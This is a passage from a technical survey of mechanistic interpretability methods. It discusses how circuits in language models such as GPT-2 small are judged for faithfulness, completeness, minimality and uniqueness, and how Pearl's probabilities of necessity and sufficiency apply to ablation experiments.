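Niels and Iván read completeness as being about which components the circuit includes. Wang and colleagues had the broader purpose of checking for "structural correspondence" between the circuit and the model. If a circuit describes how the model works, it should predict what happens when someone breaks part of the model. On this reading, it makes sense that completeness includes faithfulness, because an intact model is the case in which nothing is broken. It also makes sense that a surplus component can cause a failure, since a description with an extra working part makes wrong predictions too.

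Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research published in 2022, has the same aim but requires a more detailed hypothesis. The experimenter has to state which components matter and what each one computes, and then swaps in activations that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true. Miller and colleagues give the example of a node that supposedly detects whether the input is even. If that is all it does, replacing its activation on one even input with its activation on another should not change the output. Geiger and colleagues describe the procedure as an intervention on every connection in the network. Connections outside the circuit receive values from random inputs, while those inside it receive values from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent.

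Causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues develop, also tests changes that should affect the output. The experimenter writes a simple high-level model of the computation and matches its variables to parts of the network. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter replaces an intermediate value in both the high-level model and the network with the value from another input, then checks whether the two outputs still agree. In the even-number example, one such test would be to swap in an activation from an odd input and check that the output changes as the high-level model predicts.

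Wang and colleagues ran a small test of each kind on the heads that detect the repeated name, to check that they mainly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name. When they replaced the heads' outputs with those from sentences that had different names in the same positions, the logit difference barely changed. When they used sentences that gave a different position, the drop was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the S-Inhibition Heads, which read this signal. These results support a claim about what the heads do. The incompleteness score can't test that claim because computing it only involves switching heads off.

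*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest of these approaches and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. But such tests can't always distinguish between different descriptions of the same function. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses two descriptions that always give the same output but reach it through different intermediate steps. Both get a perfect score on causal scrubbing and on interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions on which the outputs agree.

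Few circuits meet the stricter standards. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained with most of their weights at zero, which makes their circuits unusually small. The paper accepts that any two activations it claims to be equivalent should be interchangeable, but acknowledges that its circuits fall short of full causal scrubbing. It relies on mean ablation instead, and also checks that ablating the components it considers relevant destroys the model's performance.

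### Completeness as a removal test

Many later papers use "completeness" for that last check alone. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, an earlier version of the *Sheaf Discovery* paper, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) measure how accurately the model does the task after the whole circuit is removed, because testing every subset is intractable and random samples give an unreliable approximation. Their search method also includes a penalty that is lowest when the model without the circuit gives every possible answer the same probability. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, set out both definitions and adopt the removal test for the same reason.

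*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a normalised version, which it takes from Marks and colleagues. In the notation used here, it is

$$\text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{F(M \setminus C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour survives its removal. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit scores 0 and the model without the circuit scores 1, completeness is 0.25. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measure the share of the behaviour that disappears, which they call "kill". In this example, it would be 0.75.

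The removal test exposes the problem Wang and colleagues began with. Ablating C₁ leaves C₂ running, so C₁ fails the test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a circuit of 11 neurons reproduces 95% of the probability the full model gives to the word "eat". Ablating those neurons leaves 20% of the probability in place, which suggests that something outside the circuit also supports the prediction.

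But a circuit can pass this test just by including one component that the model can't do without, a weakness the 2022 criterion doesn't share. For example, ablating the first MLP in GPT-2 small reverses the sign of the model's average logit difference on the indirect-object task. A circuit made up of this MLP alone would therefore pass the removal test, even though an MLP can't move information between token positions and so can't do the task by itself. Chen and colleagues state more generally that the smallest circuit that passes must include every route when any one of them would be sufficient, but only one component from each group that has to work together.

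Yu and colleagues tested circuits on the indirect-object task by setting everything outside them to zero, a harsher ablation than most papers use. The circuit found by ACDC, one of the automatic methods from the previous section, was right 51.6% of the time when run alone, about as good as guessing between the two names. The model without that circuit was right 50.6% of the time. The circuit from their own method scored 100% alone, and the model without it scored 49.2%. The removal test therefore gives nearly the same result for both circuits, even though only one of them can do the task alone. ACDC's circuit fails the 2022 completeness criterion even when K is empty, because it isn't faithful.

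Wu and Barez found a similar pattern in their circuits for single prompts. Methods that differed clearly in faithfulness all did well on the removal test, where the rest of the model scored close to random. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, removing the circuit reduced accuracy to exactly 0% in 69 of 75 cases and to 0.44% in the other six. These results are good evidence that the model depends on something in the circuit, but they don't show whether the circuit contains everything else the model uses.

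A large fall in performance may also mean that the circuit includes components that the model needs for almost every task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore remove the same circuit while the model does other tasks, and subtract the average damage to those tasks from the damage to the main one. Suppose removing a circuit destroys 90% of the behaviour on its main task, and 40%, 20%, 0% and 0% on four others. The average damage to the other tasks is 15%, so the net score is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. They cap the damage to the main task at 100%, so any damage beyond what patching every candidate component would cause doesn't raise the score.

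Other papers depart still further from the original definitions. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) swaps the two terms, testing faithfulness by ablating the circuit and completeness by ablating components outside it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* calls a set of 189 heads complete within certain layers because it performs well in a circuit-only run, favouring the right answer more strongly than the intact model does. It also describes "a second sense of completeness", which is whether groups of heads chosen on one set of prompts have the same effect on new ones. For instance, removing 20 of the heads that read the labels lowered the log-probability margin for the right answer by 0.74 on new prompts, while removing 20 random heads hardly changed it. Neither of these two tests compares the circuit and the model after the same ablation, so a circuit could pass both and still be incomplete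 in the 2022 sense.

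## Minimality and uniqueness: is every part needed, and is there only one such circuit?

A circuit can be faithful and complete and still contain parts that do nothing for the task. The whole model is the extreme case, since it matches itself perfectly under every ablation. Wang and colleagues use their third criterion, minimality, to exclude this kind of surplus. A circuit C is minimal if, for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components in C for which the minimality score

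$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. (The formula in the body of their paper has a misprint, but they give this version with their results.) The experimenter removes K from the circuit, then removes v as well, and measures how much the second step changes the average logit difference.

The minimality criterion includes K to account for redundancy. In the circuit that contains both of the imaginary model's identical paths, C₁ and C₂, removing one component of C₁ changes nothing, because C₂ still does the task. But if C₂ has already been removed (K = C₂), removing the same component takes the logit difference from 4 to 0, so the component counts as needed. Minimality in this sense means that each part is necessary in some context, though perhaps not in the intact model.

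A more thorough search over K makes the completeness test harder to pass and the minimality test easier, because a single K is enough to show that a circuit is incomplete or that a component is needed.

Wang and colleagues chose a set K for each of the 26 heads, usually the other heads in the same class. The table shows five of the 26 heads, where 8.10 means head 10 in layer 8.

| Head v | Class | K | Logit difference without K | Without K and v | Score as share of 3.56 |
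|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate Token | the other two heads in its class | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | the other head in its class | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 8.10 | S-Inhibition | the other three heads in its class | 1.01 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | the other two heads in its class | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | all Name Movers and Negative Name Movers | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

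All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was low. Wang and colleagues describe an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference as nontrivial, and five of the eight Backup Name Movers score below 5%. The score also ignores the direction of the effect, so heads 10.7 and 9.6 count as needed even though removing either one raises the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues "arbitrarily" kept the eight backup heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2% once the Name Movers were removed. They add that the exact selection hardly affects how the circuit behaves.

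### Parts that are needed only because of each other

A circuit can pass this test even when a large part of it is unnecessary. Niels and Iván show this with the three-node model from the previous section, in which A does the task and the constant nodes −1 and +1 cancel out. Under zero ablation, removing any one of the three nodes makes the circuit fail, so {A, −1, +1} counts as minimal with K empty for every node, even though {A} alone performs just as well.

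The test misses this because it removes only one component at a time, in addition to those already removed, and compares the result with a circuit that may already be broken. It never compares {A} with the full circuit. If the two constant nodes don't cancel exactly and add a little noise, the three-node circuit still passes, although {A} is smaller and more accurate. Even {A, −1}, which fails at the task, counts as minimal, because removing −1 repairs the circuit and so makes a large difference. Niels and Iván conclude that the score should apply to every subset of the circuit, not only to single nodes.

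Whether a circuit is minimal also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the model. Suppose we merge −1 and +1 into one node, O, whose output is always 0. Removing O changes nothing, whatever K is, so {A, O} is not minimal. If we split O back into −1 and +1, the same computation becomes a minimal circuit, so the finer division hides the surplus instead of exposing it.

Niels and Iván also try a split in the other direction, adding a node Σ that sums −1 and +1 before the result joins A's output. They argue that Σ is not needed because removing it has the same effect as removing both constants. That is true when K is empty. But when K = {−1}, the remaining +1 passes through Σ and makes the answer wrong, and removing Σ corrects it. Σ therefore passes the 2022 test and fails only a simpler one that removes one node at a time from the intact circuit.

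### Four grades of minimality

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four grades of minimality for faithful circuits. The test of faithfulness can be any yes-or-no test, such as whether the KL divergence from the model stays below a threshold.

Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six nodes feed an XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Node v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its nodes equals x₂ for every input.

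| Grade | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | {v₁, v₆} |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit in the model has fewer components | {v₁} |

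The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} has the same flaw as {A, −1, +1} because v₂ and v₃ cancel, so we can remove both together but not either one alone. Subset-minimality rules out such circuits. It still allows {v₂, v₄}, which has no unnecessary parts but is twice the size of {v₁}.

None of the four grades is equivalent to the 2022 criterion. The complete circuit, which contains both C₁ and C₂, is minimal in the 2022 sense, but it isn't even quasi-minimal, because no single removal breaks it. Pruning a model until any further removal would break the behaviour will therefore remove one of the paths. The stricter grades describe the least needed to produce the behaviour, which may be much less than the model uses.

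The grades also differ in how many tests they require. The obvious method goes through the model's components once and drops each one whose removal leaves the circuit faithful. With n components, this takes about n tests and produces a quasi-minimal circuit along the way. Repeating the pass until no single component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit in at most about n² tests. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in only about log n tests. It removes half the components, checks whether the behaviour survives, and narrows down the point at which one more removal breaks it. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, a single pass takes roughly 32,000 tests, repeated passes take up to about a billion, and the binary search takes about 15.

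A single pass is enough for subset-minimality if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, because a component that was needed early in the pass is then still needed after others are removed. The XOR network violates this condition, since {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} is not. The usual tests on language models can violate it too, because adding a Negative Name Mover can move a circuit's score away from the model's.

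Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds for a much stricter test, in which the circuit must stay close to the model over a continuous region of inputs and for every replacement value the model could produce over a region at least as large. They also assume that activations taken from different inputs can combine into a state the model could reach by itself. This is a strong assumption, since later activations normally depend on earlier ones.

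To find the smallest faithful circuit, they look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit. Suppose again that a behaviour needs head X and at least one of Y and Z. The minimal blocking sets are {X} and {Y, Z}. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one head from each, so the smallest has two heads, X and either Y or Z. Finding the smallest set of components that includes at least one from every blocking set is hard in general, but existing solvers often manage it. If the search covers only small blocking sets, the size of the set it finds is still a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit.

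Hadad and colleagues tried these methods on small image classifiers, using software that proves bounds on a network's output. Circuits checked only on sample inputs stayed within the permitted error throughout the region around those inputs in 46.5% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 9.5% on a dataset of aircraft taxiing images. The proven circuits met the requirement every time and were only slightly larger, with about 19 filters instead of 16 on CIFAR-10. But finding a proven circuit took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a fraction of a second for one checked only on samples, and current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models.

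*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find circuits of neurons in multilayer perceptrons. Deciding whether any circuit of at most a given size reproduces the network's output on a single input is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on all possible inputs. Limiting the network's depth doesn't remove the difficulty, and none of the standard kinds of approximation is available for finding the smallest circuit. But finding a quasi-minimal circuit for one input takes only polynomial time.

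These are worst-case results. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They use the results to explain the mixed record of methods like ACDC, which removes edges one at a time when doing so has little effect. Because these methods run in polynomial time, they are unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which contain at least one part that matters and possibly many that don't.

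### How large an effect has to be

All these definitions depend on a threshold. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Claudia Shi and colleagues replace this arbitrary threshold with statistical tests. In each of the three strictest tests, they assume that the circuit has an ideal property and look for evidence against that assumption.

The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the model's on each prompt. If the two are equivalent, each should score higher about half the time, and the researchers accept anything from 40% to 60%. The test ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 5 above on half the prompts and 5 below on the rest passes.

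The **independence** test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores across prompts are still statistically related to the full model's. If they are, some information relevant to the task has survived.

The minimality test removes one edge of the circuit and records the average absolute change in score. For comparison, it adds a random path to the circuit and removes one of the new edges, which is assumed to be useless. An edge is deemed unnecessary if the test rejects the hypothesis that its effect exceeds more than 90% of these comparison effects. The circuit fails if any edge is unnecessary after correcting for the number of edges tested.

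They applied the tests to six circuits. Two come from transformers compiled from hand-written programs, so the correct circuit is known. The induction circuit continues repeated text, for instance completing "Durs" with "ley" after an earlier "Dursley". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function, and the greater-than circuit predicts the later year in a date range.

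| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: proportion of a given token | pass | pass | pass |
| Compiled: reversing a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Both circuits from GPT-2 small fail every test, while the discovered circuits that pass at least one come from toy transformers. About half the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit can be removed without affecting faithfulness. This is compatible with the result that all 26 heads are needed, because Shi and colleagues remove edges instead of heads, and they remove each edge from the intact circuit without first removing a set K of other parts to reveal the effect of redundant ones.

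A pass is weaker evidence than a fail, because it only means that the test found no fault. The researchers did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a fault. When a circuit has many edges, the correction for multiple testing also makes it harder to flag any single edge as unnecessary. The docstring circuit passes the minimality test even though a few of its edges can be removed without harm. The test compares each edge with random edges, which have almost no effect in that toy model, so even an edge with very little effect can look necessary.

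A circuit can fail the strict tests without being arbitrary. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits are significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four discovered circuits also does more harm than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model.

Even a statistically reliable effect may have nothing to do with the behaviour. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, shows this in Qwen3-14B, a model with 1,600 attention heads. The model reads a hospital discharge summary and picks diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. Each code begins with a letter for a broad area of medicine, so the model chooses an area by choosing a single token. Saha Roy measures a head's importance by how much mean-ablating the head reduces the model's preference for the token it wrote.

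As a control, he applied the same procedure at points in ordinary prose where the model was not choosing a code, using a random letter as the target. Even after a standard correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%, 309 heads had a significant positive effect and 282 had a significant negative one, together 37% of the model's heads. These effects may be real, since ablating a head can reliably shift a letter's score even if the head doesn't contribute to any decision about that letter.

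Saha Roy therefore subtracts each head's average effect at these null points from its effect at real decisions. This corrected measure flagged no heads when he tested half of the null points against the other half. Ablating the eight heads that rank highest for the first letter removes 62% of the model's preference, while ablating eight random heads removes almost none of it.

Ablating large sets is less informative. Ablating the top 100 heads removes 160% of the preference, so the model now prefers something else, but ablating the bottom 100 removes 157%. The bottom set includes heads that matter for almost everything the model does. Denoising separates the two sets. Copying the top 100 into a run on another patient's summary restores 96% of the original choice, while copying the bottom 100 pushes the model further away from it.

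*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a similar problem across five models. Circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks vary little between examples of a task, and ablating them does more damage than ablating random sets of the same size. But ablating one task's circuit harms performance on an unrelated task about as much as on the original task, because the two circuits share most of their MLP blocks. Circuits of individual neurons are specific to their task but vary between examples. Every part of a circuit can therefore be needed for a task even if we learn little about that task in particular from the circuit.

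### Many circuits for one behaviour

A network can have more than one minimal circuit. In the XOR network, 16 of the 64 sets of nodes are faithful, and five of these are subset-minimal: {v₁} and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Choosing the smallest set selects {v₁}, but if v₁ were missing, the four pairs would tie.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reviews evidence of the same ambiguity in trained networks. It describes cases where several circuits reproduce a network's behaviour without error, one circuit has several interpretations, or several algorithms match the same network under causal tests. To see how one circuit can have two interpretations, suppose a neuron's output is high only when both its inputs are high. If high means "true", the neuron computes AND. If high means "false", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same neuron computes OR.

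In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each gives the right name every time when everything outside it is set to zero. They share only 96 edges, 4.1% of those that appear in either. Over 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them.

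Chen and colleagues explain this by the number of possible circuits. If each edge contributes roughly additively to the output, a network with tens of thousands of edges will have many different subsets whose contributions add up to nearly the same total. A circuit only has to give the right name a higher score than the wrong one, so small differences between these totals don't matter. The researchers conclude that each circuit is one of many valid implementations of the task, all present and active in normal operation.

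The evidence does not fully support the second part of that conclusion. If the two circuits were independent working paths like C₁ and C₂, the model could still do the task after losing one of them. But removing either one reduces the model's accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial to both circuits, or at least one circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. The search also favours circuits whose removal stops the model from doing the task, which makes this result more likely.

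All 20 circuits share 11 edges. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46, but 20 random ones would almost certainly share none. The 11 shared edges alone reach over 90% accuracy. From them, Chen and colleagues extracted a chain of three edges that runs from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output and is 86.7% accurate.

Head 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, so it may succeed alone because it suppresses "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary". That would be a real capacity of the model's parts, but not the method Wang and colleagues found in the intact model.

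Chen and colleagues argue that not even these three edges form an essential core. Cutting any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy above 99%, though cutting any two reduces it to about 31%. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded these edges found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. The researchers did find good circuits without the edges when they split the task by the order of the names. But each half is an easier task, because with a fixed order the answer is always the first name, or always the second, so a circuit can succeed without detecting the repetition.

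How many circuits there are depends partly on what they have to match. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with the goal of choosing the right name, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their edges. When the circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution, the figure rose to 34%. The choice of prompts also matters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task is faithful on another in fewer than half the pairs tested. In some pairs, neither circuit works on the other's prompts, which suggests that a single task name can cover several mechanisms.

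One reply is that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. Chen and colleagues themselves say that the circuits remain meaningful and causally relevant. Adolfi and colleagues argue that even a quasi-minimal circuit supports some predictions, since it identifies a component whose removal will break the circuit. This reply is a good defence of the claim that a particular circuit can produce a behaviour, because finding a second circuit doesn't stop the first from working.

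It is a poor defence of the claim that the model produces the behaviour through that circuit. The first of the two indirect-object circuits contains 1,062 edges that the second leaves out, so they disagree about whether the model uses each of those edges. Someone who wanted to disable the behaviour, or to predict how the model will fail after damage, would need to know which circuit was right. If both gave the same predictions for every intervention of interest, we could choose whichever was more convenient, but high accuracy in isolation and a large drop on removal are not enough to establish that they do.

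## Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, and how to count them in a network

The statement that a model needed a certain head to answer "Mary" is a claim about what the model would have answered on the same prompt without that head. Claims about what would have happened if something had been different are called counterfactuals. Pearl used them to define three probabilities of causation, mainly with people in mind. In *Probabilities of Causation*, first published in 2000, Tian and Pearl (2013) give the definitions and work out how much ordinary data can reveal about each probability.

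Let X be a cause and Y an effect, each either true or false. In a network, x means that the component is intact and x′ that an experimenter has ablated it, with whatever replacement value they chose. Similarly, y means that the model shows the behaviour and y′ that it doesn't. A subscript marks an intervention, so y_x means that the behaviour occurs when someone sets X to true, and y′_x′ means that it fails to occur when someone sets X to false. The three probabilities are

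$$\text{PN} = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y) \qquad \text{PS} = P(y_x \mid x', y') \qquad \text{PNS} = P(y_x,\, y'_{x'})$$

- PN, the probability of necessity, is the share of cases with both cause and effect in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause.
- PS, the probability of sufficiency, is the share of cases with neither cause nor effect in which adding the cause would have produced the effect.
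- PNS, the probability of necessity and sufficiency, is the share of all cases in which the effect occurs with the cause and does not occur without it.

A court needs PN to decide whether a chemical caused one person's illness, while a regulator needs PS to estimate how many healthy people would fall ill if exposed.

Prompts fall into four types: the model shows the behaviour only with the component, only without it, in both cases, or in neither. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of prompts of the first type.

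The three quantities satisfy an identity:

$$\text{PNS} = P(x,y)\,\text{PN} + P(x',y')\,\text{PS}$$

This is because the runs on prompts that respond fall into two groups. Those with the component intact show the behaviour, and make up a fraction PN of all runs with x and y. Those with the component ablated don't show it, and make up a fraction PS of all runs with x′ and y′. The two groups' shares of all runs add up to PNS.

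In ordinary use, no component is ablated, so P(x) = 1 and the identity reduces to PNS = P(y) PN. PS is then undefined, because it is conditioned on cases that never occur. Measuring PS requires some ablated runs. If the experimenter chooses which runs to ablate independently of the prompt, then PN = PNS / P(y | x) and PS = PNS / P(y′ | x′).

### Why trials on people give only a range

A trial can estimate P(y_x) from the people who got a drug and P(y_x′) from the people who didn't. But PNS depends on both outcomes in the same person, and nobody can observe both, because the illness will have changed by the time the patient could try the other option.

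Tian and Pearl treat this as a problem in linear programming. They write down the eight possible combinations of X, the outcome with the cause and the outcome without it, require their probabilities to agree with the data, and find the smallest and largest PNS that remain possible. With trial data alone, the result is

$$\max[0,\; P(y_x) - P(y_{x'})] \;\le\; \text{PNS} \;\le\; \min[P(y_x),\; P(y'_{x'})]$$

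The upper bound holds because everyone who responds counts towards both P(y_x) and P(y′_x′). The lower bound holds because the difference P(y_x) − P(y_x′) is the share of people who respond minus the share who reverse. No tighter bounds are possible without further assumptions.

One such assumption is exogeneity, which means that the people who get the treatment would respond to it in the same way as those who don't. Random assignment ensures this. P(y_x) is then the same as P(y | x), and dividing the bounds on PNS gives bounds on the other two quantities:

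$$\frac{\max[0, P(y|x) - P(y|x')]}{P(y|x)} \le \text{PN} \le \frac{\min[P(y|x), P(y'|x')]}{P(y|x)}$$

$$\frac{\max[0, P(y|x) - P(y|x')]}{P(y'|x')} \le \text{PS} \le \frac{\min[P(y|x), P(y'|x')]}{P(y'|x')}$$

Exogeneity often fails when people choose their own treatment. A trial alone then puts no limits on PN or PS for the people who chose, but a trial combined with records of what people did may do so:

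$$\max\left[0, \frac{P(y) - P(y_{x'})}{P(x,y)}\right] \le \text{PN} \le \min\left[1, \frac{P(y'_{x'}) - P(x',y')}{P(x,y)}\right]$$

$$\max\left[0, \frac{P(y_x) - P(y)}{P(x',y')}\right] \le \text{PS} \le \min\left[1, \frac{P(y_x) - P(x,y)}{P(x',y')}\right]$$

Suppose that 70% of patients recover with a drug in a trial and 30% recover without it. Outside the trial, half of 100 patients choose the drug and 35 of them recover, while 30 of the 50 who decline it also recover. The lower bound on PN is (0.65 − 0.30) / 0.35 = 1. Only 30 in 100 people would recover untreated, and the people who declined the drug account for all 30, so nobody who chose the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. The records outside the trial also lower the upper bound on PNS from 0.7 to 0.55, because by the identity, PNS can't exceed P(x,y) + P(x′,y′) = 0.35 + 0.20.

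A second assumption, monotonicity, turns the range into a single number. It says that adding the cause never prevents the effect, so nobody reverses. The lower bound on PNS is then exact, and with exogeneity all three quantities follow from two success rates:

$$\text{PNS} = P(y|x) - P(y|x')$$

$$\text{PN} = \frac{P(y|x) - P(y|x')}{P(y|x)} \qquad \text{PS} = \frac{P(y|x) - P(y|x')}{P(y'|x')}$$

Epidemiologists know the formula for PN as the excess risk ratio, 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk P(y | x) / P(y | x′). Courts have often held a defendant responsible when RR exceeds 2, which corresponds to a PN above one half. Tian and Pearl point out that people who use the ratio this way rarely state the assumptions behind it. Without monotonicity, the ratio is only a lower bound on PN, so the courts' rule is cautious.

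In a network, exogeneity holds automatically because the experimenter decides which runs to ablate, but monotonicity may not hold. At the rates that Zhang and colleagues report for the 26-head circuit, removing all the other heads would correct about 750 of GPT-2 small's answers on 100,000 prompts and spoil about 500. Someone who compared only accuracy before and after the removal would see a net gain of about 250 correct answers and might conclude that no answer depended on the removed heads.

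### One hundred prompts, run both ways

Suppose a model shows a behaviour on 70 of 100 prompts with a component intact, and on 30 of them with it ablated. The Tian and Pearl bounds then put PNS between 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and min(0.7, 0.7) = 0.7, and both ends of the range are possible.

| | With component | Without it | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds | yes | no | 40 | 70 |
| Always shows the behaviour | yes | yes | 30 | 0 |
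| Never shows it | no | no | 30 | 0 |
| Reverses | no | yes | 0 | 30 |
| **PNS** | | | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| **PN** | | | 40/70 ≈ 0.57 | 70/70 = 1 |
| **PS** | | | 40/70 ≈ 0.57 | 70/70 = 1 |

In case A, the component helps on some prompts and has no effect on the rest. In case B, it determines the outcome on every prompt, but in the opposite direction on 30 of them. The average effect is 40 percentage points in both cases. Any number of reversals from 0 to 30 would fit these averages, because each extra reversal has to be offset by one more prompt on which the component helps. PNS is therefore 0.4 plus the share of prompts that are reversals.

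To find out which case holds, the experimenter runs each of the 100 prompts twice, once with the component and once without, and counts how many prompts fall into each row. This takes 200 forward passes, but no new ones are needed if the two averages were measured on the same prompts. The experimenter then only has to pair the two results for each prompt instead of totaling the columns separately.

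With only the two average rates, PNS could still be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, even if the same rates came from a million prompts. The paired count has only ordinary sampling error. If the 100 prompts are a random sample and 40 respond, the share in the whole population is probably between about 30% and 50%, and a larger sample would narrow that range.

Counting requires a yes-or-no behaviour. If the behaviour is that "Mary" has a higher logit than "John", an ablation that lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0.1 does not remove the behaviour, but one that lowers it from 0.1 to −0.1 does. Experimenters can choose another threshold, or several, but PN, PS and PNS always depend on that choice.

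### Conditioning instead of intervening

Some work on explaining AI uses the same names for different quantities. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, want to explain the predictions of any model f, such as one that decides on loans, by finding conditions c on its inputs that account for an outcome y. They define

$$\text{PS}(c,y) = P(f(z) = y \mid c(z) = 1) \qquad \text{PN}(c,y) = P(c(z) = 1 \mid f(z) = y)$$

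Here z is a case drawn from a distribution that the user chooses. Watson and colleagues define PS as the share of cases that have the outcome, among those that meet the condition, and PN as the share that meet the condition, among those that have the outcome. They compare PS and PN to the precision and recall of a classifier that predicts the outcome from the condition.

Neither definition contains a subscript. Applied to the 200 runs above, with "the component is intact" as the condition, both equal 0.7 in case A and in case B. PN also depends on how often the condition holds. If the experimenter ablated only 10% of the runs, PN would rise to 0.63 / 0.66, or about 0.95, though the model would be the same. In ordinary use every component is intact, so every component would have a PN of 1, including those that do nothing.

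An experimenter could instead use the condition that a component is strongly active. That brings back the problem of the two heads that copy the same signal, only one of which affects the output. Both heads would be active on the same prompts and get the same scores, but Pearl's PN is 0 for the head that doesn't affect the output.

This isn't a mistake by Watson and colleagues, who give Pearl's definitions alongside their own and let the user build the distribution from interventions, so that a condition can refer to how a case was produced. Their measures suit a loan applicant who wants a short list of conditions that covers most refusals, but we need Pearl's measures to say that a component produced an output.

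### Can an experiment on a network support a counterfactual claim?

Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The first rung concerns association, such as whether certain activations occur together with refusals. The second concerns intervention, such as whether changing those activations makes refusals rarer on average. The third concerns counterfactuals, such as whether a particular prompt would have led to a refusal if the activations had been different. Evidence from one rung is not in general enough to answer a question on a higher one.

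Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place the usual claims of necessity on the third rung of Pearl's causal ladder (counterfactuals) and most of the evidence for them on the second (interventions). A typical patching experiment shows that intervening on a set of components S changes the output distribution on average over prompts. Calling S necessary means that, for a specific input, the output would have been different without S. They add that claiming to have found "the" mechanism also requires ruling out other sets that would work equally well, which is a separate question from necessity.

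To see how common such mismatches are, they audited 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. They assigned each claim one rung for the method behind it and one for its wording. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% had wording on a higher rung than the method (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). Most of these were one rung too high, such as when an ablation result is described as showing that a component is "necessary". The wording was two rungs too high for 12.4% of all the claims, which typically said that a model "encodes" some property when the method was to train a classifier to read that property from the activations.

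The audit is a rough measure of wording. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the main annotation. When it and six other language models classified the claims again, their agreement on the rung of the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A cautious phrase such as "may encode" counted the same as "encodes", and "the circuit" counted as a claim of uniqueness even if the writer only meant the circuit they had found. When Joshi and colleagues recalculated the figure without the 12 claims that counted as too high only because of such conventions, it fell to 47.0%. They also say that nobody should cite it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

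*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) makes the opposing argument that "counterfactuals are easy to obtain" in a neural network, because the experimenter can access every node and has complete control over the computation. They are difficult to obtain in settings such as clinical trials, which Mueller says is why many rival theories of causation exist. Mueller also co-wrote the position paper, so the two views may be closer than they look.

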